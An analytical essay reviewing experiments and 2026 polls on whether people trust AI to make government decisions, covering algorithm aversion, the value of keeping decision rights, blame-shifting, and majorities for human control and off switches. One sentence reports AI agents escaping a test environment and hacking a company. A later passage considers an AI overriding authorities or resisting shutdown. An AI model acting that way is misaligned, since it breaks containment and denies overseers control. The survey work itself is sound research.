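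The texts also presented the drawbacks as established facts, in strong language. In the tax version of dependency, the authority had laid off numerous auditors, nobody had the expertise to trace a recent series of errors, and the authority was "at the mercy of the AI system". The tax version of contestability ended with "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". People who accept such descriptions can hardly avoid reporting a loss of control. In one tax version, respondents read that "an anonymous machine" made the most important decisions, and then rated whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affect their lives. The similar wording probably mattered little by itself, since the other two tax versions lacked the phrase and raised the sense of lost control just as much.

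Stating a risk as a fact also removes the uncertainty that a real government would face. Trust was about 3.7 for AI with benefits only, about 2.7 with a drawback, and 3.2 for human officials. If trust fell in proportion to the chance that the drawback would happen, AI would keep its lead over officials as long as people thought that chance was below one half:

(3.7 − 3.2) / (3.7 − 2.7) = 0.5

People rarely weigh risks this precisely, and many would reject an AI system long before the odds of losing control reached 50%. The calculation shows only that someone could be as put off by the drawbacks as these respondents were and still prefer AI, if she thought the drawbacks were unlikely. It does not apply to the sense of lost control, which was higher under AI than under officials even when nothing had gone wrong.

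It is also hard to tell which drawback lowered support. In a trial run with another 301 people, Wuttke and colleagues found that each text conveyed its intended problem but also the other two. For example, agreement that it is difficult to scrutinise government decisions rose by 1.00 points after the text on assessability, 0.92 after the one on contestability and 0.83 after the one on dependency. The texts overlap, since the one on contestability mentions staff cuts and the one on dependency mentions decisions that nobody can correct. People may have concluded from all three that nobody controls the system, which would explain why the results are so similar.

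In welfare, where officials had the longest delays and the lowest trust, the texts on dependency and contestability lowered trust by only about 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Describing officials' faults more fully may therefore shrink AI's disadvantage, though welfare differs from tax and bail in other ways. But the sense of lost control rose by at least a point for every drawback in every subject, so it does not depend on making the officials look good.

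### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues fear a "failure by success," in which an AI system saves time and money and trust in government rises. Encouraged, officials give it more tasks and let human skills lapse. Eventually citizens notice that nobody can explain the system, challenge it or do without it, and trust falls below where it started.

The experiment supports the beginning and the end of this story, but it can't show that one leads to the other, because nobody lived through the change. Participants who read about AI's drawbacks stood in for a future public that knows more about them. For the story to come true, offices would have to lose control as they used AI more, and citizens would have to notice. Green's research on human oversight makes the loss of control believable, but citizens may not notice it. A taxpayer whose refund arrives in two days has little reason to ask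 whether anybody checked it. Trust could then stay high while control disappeared, which would be worse for democracy than the outcome the researchers describe, since voters would have no reason to object.

It is also unknown how long the effects last. Respondents answered the questions straight after reading each text, half finished the whole survey within six and a half minutes, and the researchers did not interview them again. In real politics, a minister would answer the critics, and the news would move on or bring another scandal. Settled attitudes may also count for more than any one message. In a 2023 experiment in Belgium by Kleizen and colleagues, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, general information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust in government projects or their support for them. Their existing privacy concerns and their trust in government or AI were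 better predictors. The Belgian information was general and reassuring, while the British texts were specific and alarming, so it is unsurprising that the British texts had more immediate effect.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

People learn about errors by watching as well as by reading, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed people the errors themselves in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real former students had done compared with their classmates, using details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

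Some participants first made 15 practice predictions about students and saw the true results. Others saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

The model predicted better than the humans in all five studies, but participants who had seen it make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain this, because the result also held in a study where the human was another, anonymous participant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. They compare this with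 a driver who forgives himself for choosing a slow route but stops using a satnav that does the same.

Poll respondents who judge an imaginary AI are like the participants who had seen nothing. They can give it the benefit of the doubt, and some would probably withdraw their support after its first public failure, even if the officials it replaced had failed more often. This reaction to errors also makes it harder for an AI to win people's consent with a good record. If an AI managed a country's water for ten years and the government published every error, the AI could lose support even though parliament had done worse.

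Dietvorst and colleagues call this reaction a mistake, and in their task it was one, since participants who rejected the model could expect to earn less. In government, it may be reasonable to judge a machine's errors more harshly. If one of an office's 50 clerks misreads a rule, about 2% of the claims it covers go wrong, and a colleague may spot the mistake. If one AI handles every claim and misreads the rule, all the claims it covers go wrong. The experiment did not involve this risk, because each prediction affected only one participant's bonus.

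People seem more willing to accept algorithms when they keep some control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up to the first study, people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. But in a benefits office, an official would usually make the adjustments, and the claimant would have to trust the official to make them well.

### Accuracy, appeals and human involvement

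Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, tested whether human involvement reassures the public. In December 2019, they surveyed 2,143 people in the UK, asking them to choose between pairs of systems for processing permit applications. Each person made five choices about work visas and five about residents' parking permits. In this conjoint experiment, the systems differed at random in several features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people picked a system.

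The descriptions gave the algorithm's accuracy as 80%, 90% or 99%, and the human share of the decision ranged from none to 75%. The systems also differed in their cost, in whether applicants could appeal and in whether the public could find out how the algorithm worked. The developer varied for visas, and the use of applicants' personal data varied for parking permits. These descriptions present drawbacks more neutrally than a story about a system out of control, and they separate features that Wuttke and colleagues' texts combined.

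Accuracy and cost mattered most. Human involvement usually helped, but its effect was small by comparison. The title of the University of Exeter's press release about the study, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, does not reflect this. Human involvement also did little to make up for other faults. People disliked an inaccurate or secretive system about as much when humans made most of the decision as when they made none of it. The one clear exception was that people minded expensive parking permits less if officials did more of the work.

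The result for accuracy is surprising, because an algorithm that gets a fifth of its decisions wrong should do less harm if it contributes only a quarter of each decision. Respondents may have judged each row of the table separately, or they may have doubted that officials would catch the errors. Anthropic's later test, in which few people refused a dangerous command, suggests that such doubt would probably be justified.

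People did not always want more human involvement either. One group read that councils have a lot of discretion in awarding parking permits, which they base on need and caring responsibilities. This group preferred a human share of only 25%. Horvath and colleagues did not ask why, but the university's summary attributes it to worries about human bias. In the slider experiments, by contrast, workers paid to have a human who was free to depart from the rule. This may be because a council official could favour friends or neighbours, while the decider in the laboratory saw only how much work each student had done.

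Horvath and colleagues' respondents could not choose a system without AI, so the study cannot show how many would accept AI at all. It shows which drawbacks put people off most when they have to choose some form of AI.

Accuracy also seems to matter more when people can compare two systems. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, asked 2,661 Germans about algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer, and randomly varied how well the algorithm performed. Each person saw only one level of performance, and few people know whether 90% is a good score for a burglary forecast without another score to compare it with. Performance mattered much less to respondents than how important they thought the problem was and how far they trusted the organisation using the algorithm. Part of that contrast comes from the method, because the researchers assigned performance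 at random but only measured trust, and people who feel positive about public institutions in general may well rate both the organisation and the algorithm highly. A higher success rate likewise helped Bigman and Gray's hospital computer only among people who could compare it with a doctor.

The same seems to be true of safeguards. In Horvath and colleagues' tables, allowing appeals made people more likely to choose a system. But *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a Max Planck Society article about research on AI in welfare decisions, reports that telling some participants that claimants could appeal the AI's decisions to human administrators raised trust slightly and hardly changed their overall opinion of the AI.

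Drawbacks may appear to hurt support more than safeguards help it because the studies presented them differently. Wuttke and colleagues gave each drawback a long, vivid paragraph, while the safeguard in the welfare research was an option to appeal that participants knew was hypothetical. People might respond more to a paragraph in which a claimant appeals, a caseworker finds the error within a week and the office pays what it owes.

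### What a fair test would look like

A basic comparison has to describe the official and the AI in the same words. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, did this for citizens' discussions of policy. Each of 1,850 Germans read descriptions of six jobs, such as checking facts, summarising arguments and moderating the debate, with three randomly credited to AI and three to humans. When AI did the job, people were less willing to join the discussion and expected the discussion to be of lower quality. That difference measures the effect of the AI itself, before anybody has mentioned a drawback.

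A fair test would do the same with the drawbacks. Participants would read about a benefits office in which either officials or an AI decide claims. Some would also read one of these sentences, with the same wording for both deciders:

| Drawback | What participants read about officials or the AI |
|---|---|
| Poor assessability | Letters rejecting a claim give no reasons. |
| Dependency | An outside company runs the service, and replacing it would take two years. |
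| Poor contestability | Claimants who object wait six months for a review. |

Let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be the average trust in the government without and with the drawback when the AI decides, and *H*₀ and *H*₁ the same for officials. The extra loss of trust caused by the AI is

*E* = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) − (*H*₀ − *H*₁)

In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, *A*₀ − *A*₁ was about 1.0. *H*₀ − *H*₁ is unknown because the experiment had no version in which officials were beyond control. If it is also about 1.0, *E* is about zero, and people dislike unaccountable offices whoever runs them. If it is 0.4, more than half of the drop in support is specific to AI. With 500 people in each of the four groups, and answers as spread out as in the British experiment, chance would normally move *E* by no more than about 0.25 points.

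Several smaller changes would also help. Half of the participants could read the drawback stated as a fact and half as a risk with a stated probability. The descriptions of benefits and drawbacks should be of similar length and come in random order, since in the British texts the drawback always came last. Another group would read about a safeguard in as much detail as others read about a drawback. The researchers should ask whether to keep the system, give officials more control over it or go back to officials alone, instead of whether the state should use more or less AI. They should ask the same people again a month later.

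Having people use a system would be a stronger test than having them read about one. In *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk for public services while a person secretly played the part of the machine, a method called "Wizard of Oz". A study this small can reveal problems but not measure public opinion. In a larger version, the kiosk could wrongly reject applications, and half of the participants could get an official to correct the error within minutes. If only the other half turned against the kiosk, the chance to correct an error would matter more to support than the error itself.

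## What people choose when the choice has consequences

Survey respondents have nothing at stake in their answers, while participants in experiments with real money have a little. Competing interpretations of the polls predict different results in these experiments. If the polls show what people want, about the same share should choose an AI when their own earnings depend on it. If many respondents have no settled opinion, the shares should shift once people have a reason to think. If people give up control in practice whatever they say, they should choose an AI more often than the polls suggest.

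### Why the bias could run either way

Economists use the term hypothetical bias for the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has consequences. If 40 of 100 people say they would let an algorithm divide a prize, and 25 of 100 similar people let it divide a real one, the bias is 15 percentage points. In a familiar example, people often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay.

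Polls could overstate or understate support for government by AI. Saying yes is an easy way to complain about politicians or to sound open to technology. A woman who dislikes her council can tell a pollster that an algorithm should set the budget, then hesitate if it is going to set her own housing support next month, in which case the poll overstates how much she favors the idea.

It is also easy to insist in a survey that humans should decide, but a benefits claimant who insists on it might have to wait six weeks. Bambauer and Risch's respondents mostly preferred a human until the algorithm was faster or cheaper, and even those savings were hypothetical. If people abandon the principle when real money or time is at stake, polls understate how much authority they would let AI have.

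To measure the bias, researchers would have to give two randomly assigned groups the same choice, with real consequences for only one group. None of the experiments described here did this, so any differences between their results and those of the polls may be due to the stakes, the wording, the participants or the kind of decision.

### The price of keeping a decision

People may want to make a decision themselves even when somebody else would do better for them. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to measure how much people value making their own decisions. The large majority of their participants valued the power to decide for its own sake.

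Suppose Ana can decide how to invest some money, and her own decision is worth 100 euros to her. An agent offers to decide for her. If she cared only about money, she would accept whenever the agent's decision was worth more than 100 euros. But she accepts only when it is worth more than 115 euros. If it is worth 110, she turns down the offer, knowingly giving up 10 euros to keep control. The 15-euro gap is the value she places on control.

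The gap can mislead if the calculation ignores risk. An agent who offers an even chance of 230 euros or nothing is also offering 115 on average, but a cautious person might refuse this without caring who decides. The experimenter therefore needs to measure both the point at which Ana is indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, and how much she values the same two gambles when nobody's decision right is involved. The difference between those two values is the value she places on control. Ana must also believe the offer, since otherwise part of the 15 euros reflects mistrust.

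A person with a gap like Ana's can consistently say that AI would decide better and still refuse to let it decide. Suppose people's own decisions are each worth 100, and they will delegate only if they think an AI's decision would be worth at least 115. If 37% think it would be worth more than 100 but only 4% think it would be worth at least 115, then 37% will tell a pollster that AI would decide better and 4% will hand over the decision. Those are roughly the two figures in CIP's ninth Global Dialogue. Nobody has measured how much people value control over such choices, so the match shows only that this explanation could work.

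The method can also separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of delegating. If Ana wants 115 from a human agent and 115 from an AI, she is equally reluctant to delegate to either. If she wants 115 from the human and 130 from the AI, half of the 30 premium she demands from the AI is because it is an AI.

Part of the premium may be easy to remove, since people accepted Dietvorst and colleagues' imperfect forecasting algorithm once they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Such small adjustments are unlikely to have improved the forecasts much, so people may have valued having a say for its own sake, though some probably thought their corrections helped.

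Ana's example differs from politics in one respect, because the decision is hers to make. A resident of a city of 100,000 has one vote for the council that sets the budget, so she would lose very little personal control if an algorithm replaced the council. She would, however, lose her share of the voters' joint power to dismiss whoever decides. People might therefore want to keep control of decisions about their own lives but not mind much who makes decisions they never controlled.

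### Dividing two players' earnings

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) put people in that position, with somebody else deciding either way. They recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg and ran the experiment online. Twenty acted as deciders. The other 192 first earned tokens in three tasks that stood for luck, effort and talent. They could earn 100 tokens from a coin toss, 100 for each of two grids of digits in which they counted the zeros against the clock, and 100 for solving a puzzle from an intelligence test.

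The researchers then paired the players and showed them what both had earned. Each player chose whether a human third party or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two players disagreed, the computer picked one player's choice at random. Players made this choice six times, with different partners, and learned the results only at the end.

The human was one of the deciders, who were told only to make a fair decision and earned 10 euros whatever they decided. The algorithm imitated 506 people in the UK and Germany who had said in an earlier survey how they would divide such tokens. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, about 76% of the survey participants left the tokens alone and 22% split them equally. The algorithm therefore made these choices with the same probabilities. Players knew that the algorithm used a survey of several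 hundred people but did not know the percentages.

The division had no correct answer. Chugunova and Luhan distinguish four principles that a fair-minded person might follow:

| Principle | Luck tokens | Effort tokens | Talent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Share equally | Share equally | Share equally |
| Choice egalitarian | Share equally | Earner keeps | Share equally |
| Meritocratic | Share equally | Earner keeps | Earner keeps |
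| Libertarian | Earner keeps | Earner keeps | Earner keeps |

Players chose the algorithm in 733 of 1,152 cases, or 63.6%. The paper's test for chance treats these choices as independent, although each of the 192 players made six. But even if every player had made the same choice all six times, chance would hardly ever produce a majority this large.

This is much more enthusiasm for a machine than surveys of moral decisions would suggest. Neither player could appeal or change the division, so the algorithm had almost sovereign authority, though only for a few minutes and over a few euros.

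### Fear of bias and other explanations

Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer a human decider unless they had reason to suspect him of bias. To create that suspicion without drawing on real prejudices, they first had every player pick the nicer of two paintings. People sometimes favour those who share even a trivial taste with them, so the experimenters later showed some players their own choice, their partner's and the human decider's.

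Players picked the algorithm about as often with the information (63.9%) as without it (63.2%). The share was 63.4% when the decider's taste matched only the player's and 64.6% when it matched only the partner's. Players had noticed the paintings, since seeing the information lowered their later ratings of fairness and satisfaction by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

Taste in paintings gives people little reason to fear a judge, though. Facing a political opponent made Americans more willing to let an algorithm set interest rates, but nobody in Hamburg faced one. There were also only about 250 choices on each side, so a modest shift of less than about eight percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

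If fear of bias does not explain why most players chose the algorithm, they may have liked that it treats all cases alike, which Chugunova and Luhan suggest but call speculation. The algorithm's description offers another possible reason. Players were choosing between one stranger's idea of fairness and the combined ideas of several hundred people, and a person might prefer the larger group for the same reason she would prefer a jury to a single judge. The researchers doubt that players were trying to avoid an eccentric individual, because players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. But a person who is willing to take risks with money may still want many people's views to count.

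The slider experiments support the jury explanation. In those experiments, a computer applying a rule that one fellow student had voted for was much less popular than a human who was free to change the rule. In Hamburg, adding a human decider who had to follow the survey would have settled the question. If that human had been as popular as the algorithm, the 63.6% would measure support for government by opinion poll, which doesn't require AI.

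Players who had out-earned their partner through effort were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose the human, and those who had done so through talent were about 11 points more likely, though the figure for talent is less certain. They may have expected a person to respect what they had achieved, but the human deciders divided the tokens more equally than the algorithm did.

### Choosing the algorithm and preferring the human's decisions

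After the last round, players rated how happy they were with each division and how fair it was. They rated the same division about a quarter of a point higher on both questions when a human had made the decision than when an algorithm had. The evidence is stronger for happiness than for fairness. *Ruled by Robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that players found human and algorithmic decisions equally fair, and in the published version the difference in fairness is small enough that some of the statistical checks do not detect it.

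Players gave their worst ratings to divisions that followed none of the four principles, such as one that split the tokens a player had worked for but let the partner keep the winnings from the coin toss. They rated these divisions 1.38 points lower for fairness, but did not rate a decision lower for following a principle they did not hold. Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, they judged the algorithm no more harshly than a human for the same inconsistency.

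The algorithm was inconsistent more often, in 13% of its decisions against 3% of the humans'. This was a flaw of its design, because it drew a separate answer for each type of token and so could mix principles that no single person would have combined. Chugunova and Luhan conclude that a more coherent algorithm would probably overcome the drop in satisfaction. Their own figures make that doubtful. The extra inconsistency cost the algorithm an average of

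(0.13 − 0.03) × 1.38 ≈ 0.14 points

for fairness. The quarter-point advantage of human decisions comes on top of this, since the researchers had already allowed for inconsistency when they estimated it. A perfectly coherent algorithm would have closed little more than a third of the gap.

The same people mostly chose the algorithm and then liked its decisions less. They had no chance to choose again, so this does not show that they regretted their choice. Players who got the decider they wanted were no happier with the result than those who did not. People gave similar ratings in further groups where the researchers assigned the decider and nobody had a choice. If a government let claimants pick a human or an algorithm, many might therefore pick the algorithm without being any more satisfied afterwards.

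The stakes were also lower than "real money" implies. Switching from the human to the algorithm raised the algorithm's chance of deciding by 50 percentage points, whatever the partner chose. Only one of the six pairs counted for payment, so each choice had a one-in-twelve chance of affecting who decided a player's pay. A hundred tokens were worth between 1 and 6 euros. Even if the human's and the algorithm's decisions were certain to differ by a hundred tokens in the player's pay, the choice between them was worth between 8 and 50 cents on average. A player could reasonably have picked the algorithm out of curiosity.

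### Deciding with somebody else's money

Unlike those players, ministers and officials make decisions whose consequences fall on other people. In *Rage against the machine* (Gogoll and Uhl, 2018), participants chose whether a person or a machine would carry out a calculation task that determined a third person's earnings. People hesitated to give the task to a machine, and observers judged those who did rather critically. Neither trust in the machine nor its expected usefulness explained this reluctance, so Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may dislike the use of machines in moral matters in itself.

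The task was arithmetic and counted as moral only because another person's money depended on it. If people hesitate even then, they should hesitate more over sentencing or welfare. But the follow-up, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, did not find this hesitation.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, gave 149 participants at a German university ten visual puzzles. The participants then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count towards somebody else's payment. For about half, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make mistakes as often as the people in the room. Everybody saw how well their potential agent performed.

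Among participants who could delegate to a human, 46% did so, compared with 56% of those who could delegate to the algorithm. The difference may well be due to chance, since with samples of this size the true gap could be anything from about 6 points in favour of the human to 26 in favour of the algorithm. Participants who thought they had made more errors on the puzzles were more willing to delegate, which was sensible because another person's money was at stake.

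It is unclear why the aversion vanished. Gogoll and Uhl's participants chose between a human and a machine, while each of Feier and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of agent and compared it with themselves. The puzzles also differed, because Feier and colleagues wanted a visual task in which an algorithm could plausibly fail. If either difference explains the result, the aversion depends on details that a pollster would leave out.

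### Who takes the blame

Feier and colleagues also tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from blame. Each participant could add up to 4 euros to the earnings of the person who had decided for them, or take up to 4 euros away. They had to say what they would do in each possible case before learning what had happened. The averages, in euros, were:

| What the person did, and the result | Group with a human agent | Group with a machine agent |
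|---|---|---|
| Used own answer, success | +2.03 | +2.38 |
| Delegated, success | +2.09 | +2.70 |
| Used own answer, failure | +0.73 | +0.85 |
| Delegated, failure | +0.83 | +1.30 |

After a failure, people who had relied on a machine received 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves. People who had relied on another human received only 10 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine can help people avoid punishment, and warn that companies could exploit this.

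The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The key comparison is between the 44 cents and the 10 cents, and the reported results imply that chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in five. People who delegated to a machine also received 32 cents more after a success, so participants may have been slightly more generous to them whatever the outcome. The average payment was positive in every row, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

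Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, looked for a similar effect in the people making the decision. They used a dictator game, in which players decide how much of a sum of money to keep and how much to give to somebody who has no say. Players made the decision with either another person or a machine. Those who shared it with a machine did not feel noticeably less responsible or less guilty, and they did not choose very differently.

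If machines do shield people from blame, officials have a reason to hand over decisions whether or not the machine decides better. But blame can also fall on the people closest to the machine, as in Green's account of a police chief who blamed his officers for a false facial recognition match. Participants in the German experiment did not seem to expect less blame for delegating to a machine, and they delegated to a human about as readily. A minister with advisers and a press office may be quicker to see that a machine could shield them from blame.

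### Working under a machine

In all these experiments, people chose who or what would decide a single task. A laboratory obedience experiment instead had either a person or a robot tell participants to keep going at a tedious task. Those instructed by the robot protested earlier and more often, and quit sooner. About half of them still carried on to the end, despite having tried to protest.

The participants' obedience is weak evidence that they accepted the robot's authority. They had agreed to take part in a study and may have felt they were obeying the researchers who set it up. Citizens could be in a similar position under government by AI. Someone who pays a fine set by an algorithm may be deferring to the state, and would pay just as promptly if a clerk had set it.

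Bai and colleagues, cited by Chugunova and Luhan, studied an Alibaba warehouse in which workers received their lists of goods to collect from either an algorithm or a human manager. Workers thought the algorithm's lists were fairer, and productivity rose. Their livelihood was at stake, so this is a stronger test than an experiment with a few euros at stake. But the algorithm allocated tasks within limits that managers had set, and the workers did not choose it. Many people in warehouses also suspect the boss of having favourites, so the algorithm may have looked good by comparison.

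### Voting for an AI

Voters can hand over real power, and a few candidates have asked them to give some of it to an AI. In 2018 a candidate for mayor of Tama, a city in greater Tokyo, promised to use AI to govern. In 2024 "AI Steve" stood for the British Parliament and "VIC" ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. All three campaigns lost heavily. In each case a human would have held the office and could have limited the AI's influence or stopped using it at any time.

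The defeats are poor evidence that voters reject government by AI. A sincere supporter might still have voted for somebody with a chance of winning. Independent candidates without a party or much money usually do badly whatever they propose, so the results should be compared with those of human independents who had similar budgets and press coverage. The votes they did win are equally hard to interpret, since some people will have voted for the novelty or against everyone else on the ballot. A single vote also hardly ever decides an election, least of all for a candidate nobody expects to win, so casting one has about as little effect on the outcome as answering a poll.

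### Small stakes and permanent power

Most participants in these experiments could lose only a few euros, and the algorithm's power ended with the session. People could lose far more under a sovereign AI, and its power would last longer. These differences can reverse a person's choice even if her opinion of the AI stays the same.

Suppose that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that an algorithm would earn her 10 euros more per round than a human decider, and a 40% chance that it would earn her 20 euros less. One round is enough to show her which is true. Her expected gain from choosing the algorithm depends on the terms:

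| Terms | Expected gain compared with the human decider |
|---|---|
| One round only | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 euros |
| Ten rounds, and she can dismiss the algorithm after the first | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = +52 euros |
| Ten rounds, and she cannot dismiss it | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 euros |

A person might gladly accept the algorithm on trial but refuse to be bound to it. A researcher who offered her only the trial would record her as a supporter of algorithmic rule. She values the trial highly because it limits her loss to one bad round.

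An experiment that handed over power would have to remove this protection. A group could elect a human or an algorithm to serve for many rounds. The winner would set each member's contribution and the fines for not paying, and the group would have to pay a fee to remove the winner later. The amount members would pay in advance to keep the right of removal would show how much they value human override, as Ana's 15 euros showed how much she valued her own decision. Researchers could then raise the sums at stake and see whether this amount rises in proportion or faster.

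Until someone runs such an experiment, the existing ones are more informative about people who refuse than about people who accept. A player in Hamburg who would not trust an algorithm with a few euros is unlikely to want one to govern, but a player who chose the algorithm may have done so because little was at stake.

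## Whether people want to keep the power to overrule and shut down AI

The evidence so far on whether people want to be able to stop a powerful AI comes from polls, most of them American and from 2026. Large majorities, often above 80%, want humans to stay in control. No experiment has yet tested whether people would pay to keep the right to remove an algorithm they elected.

The implications are less clear for the minority who think AI would govern better than politicians. They might also accept an AI that humans cannot correct, particularly if they distrust the officials who would otherwise have the power to shut it down. But people can think well of a decision-maker and still want to be able to stop it. Airline passengers may trust the autopilot more than the pilot and still want a pilot on board, because even a very good system can fail in a way nobody foresaw.

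### The 28% who would let AI override authorities

The most directly relevant result is from the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, in which 28% of participants agreed that an AI should "override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome". The review summarises the question rather than quoting it, and does not identify which of that year's six rounds the result came from. If it came from a single round of about 1,000 people, the margin of sampling error is about three points either way.

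The condition at the end of the statement probably raised agreement. Participants had to imagine an AI that had already calculated a better outcome, and many would have assumed it was right. For them, disagreeing meant choosing a worse outcome for the sake of a rule. The summary does not mention a case where the AI calculates wrongly or has a different idea of "better" from the people it overrides.

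The statement leaves open whether officials could respond afterwards, so someone could agree with it and still expect a ministry to be able to switch the system off, without accepting an AI that refuses to shut down.

Much of the figure could also come from participants who agree with any statement. If 10% of participants do this, about 20% of the others really supported the idea, but if 20% do, only 10% of the others did.

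The 28% and the roughly 37% who think AI would decide better than elected representatives may overlap heavily or not at all. CIP could find out by asking both questions in one survey round and publishing the overlap.

A clearer question would describe a city council that orders its budget AI to stop, and ask whether the AI should obey even if it calculates that stopping would be worse for the city. The American polls on human control cover whether people want an off switch, but not whether an AI may resist it.

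### Majorities for human control

The highest figures come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute recruited them through online panels that anyone can join, and weighted the results to match the electorate. Respondents agreed or disagreed with three statements about control:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
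| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| The risk of losing control of AI is serious, and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it | 84% | 7% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 82% | 8% |

Acquiescence could explain only a small part of figures this large. If 10% of voters would agree with any statement, about 84% of the others would still want an off switch. A bigger weakness is that respondents did not have to give up anything for an off switch, so their answers reveal little about how much they would sacrifice to have one.

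Respondents also had to decide what an off switch is. The AI Policy Institute describes three layers at which people can control an AI: restricting the specialised chips it needs, withdrawing access to the model or limiting what it can do, and cutting the data centre's power and network connections. A city whose budget AI runs on a company's servers could stop using the system but could not stop the model itself. The 86% want a switch to exist, but they were not asked when they would use it.

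The poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that about 8 in 10 Americans consider it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. It has a similar limitation, because respondents rated several goals separately and could call all of them important. According to the Los Angeles Times, about as many gave the same rating to protecting the country's workforce, and about half gave it to promoting innovation. The ratings show that human control ranks near the top of the list, but they don't show what people would give up for it.

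Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The wording gave respondents a reason to say no, though a weak one for people who already think AI is moving too fast.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 American adults online in July 2026. It asked about decisions about individuals, which is closer to government by AI than asking about AI in general. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all. Only 26% would let AI assist with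 parole decisions but not make them, and 34% said the same of hiring.

Americans are cautious even about an advisory role for AI when the decision concerns a particular person. Participants in CIP's ninth Global Dialogue were more favorable, mostly preferring AI help to human help with local services and budgets. They would have been using the AI themselves, whereas a parole applicant has no control over the system that assesses him.

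### When people grant that the AI is better

A person might want control over AI only because she doubts its abilities. To test this, a survey has to ask respondents to assume that the AI is capable, then ask them about control. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, came close to doing this. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would outperform the best humans at almost every mental task and coordinate complex global systems better than human-led institutions.

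Even so, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop it (30% of all respondents) or that companies should do so only after confirming that humans could control it and make it safe. About 16% were content for companies to build it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. About two-thirds (65%) thought that the possibility of AI replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop it, and fewer than a quarter called it a bad reason.

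About two-thirds of the same respondents said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that losing control of it was a good reason not to, so at least about a third must have given both answers. Most people who see the benefits therefore do not seem to think that the benefits remove the need for control.

The wording gave respondents reasons both to support and to oppose building such an AI. The description stressed the AI's abilities, but it also mentioned "extreme risks" and the view of many researchers that such systems could improve themselves within weeks. Respondents judged whether companies should build such an AI, not whether it should govern, so a person who objected to anything superhuman might still accept a weaker system in charge of the budget.

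Knowing more about AI seems to make people more cautious about it. Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about current AI, and 77% of the best informed considered loss of control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of the least informed. Inattention may explain part of this difference, since people who click through a survey without reading it would do badly on the test and also give scattered answers about risk.

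### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Questions about the pace of AI development relate even less directly to government by AI, but the answers show how far people would go to keep control. The answers also depend a lot on which options a poll offers, as in polls about AI rulers.

The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast was about the same in February and September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports 64% in an AP-NORC poll conducted from 24 to 28 September. Between the two polls, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident does not seem to have changed the share much, though the polls are not identical. In the Pew poll, 19%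 said the pace was about right and 16% were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% said it was about right, but nearly everyone chose an answer about speed, so some people without an opinion may have chosen that middle answer.

Support for stopping development is much less stable:

| Poll | What respondents chose between | Share for a pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% |
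| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Supporting or opposing an immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% |

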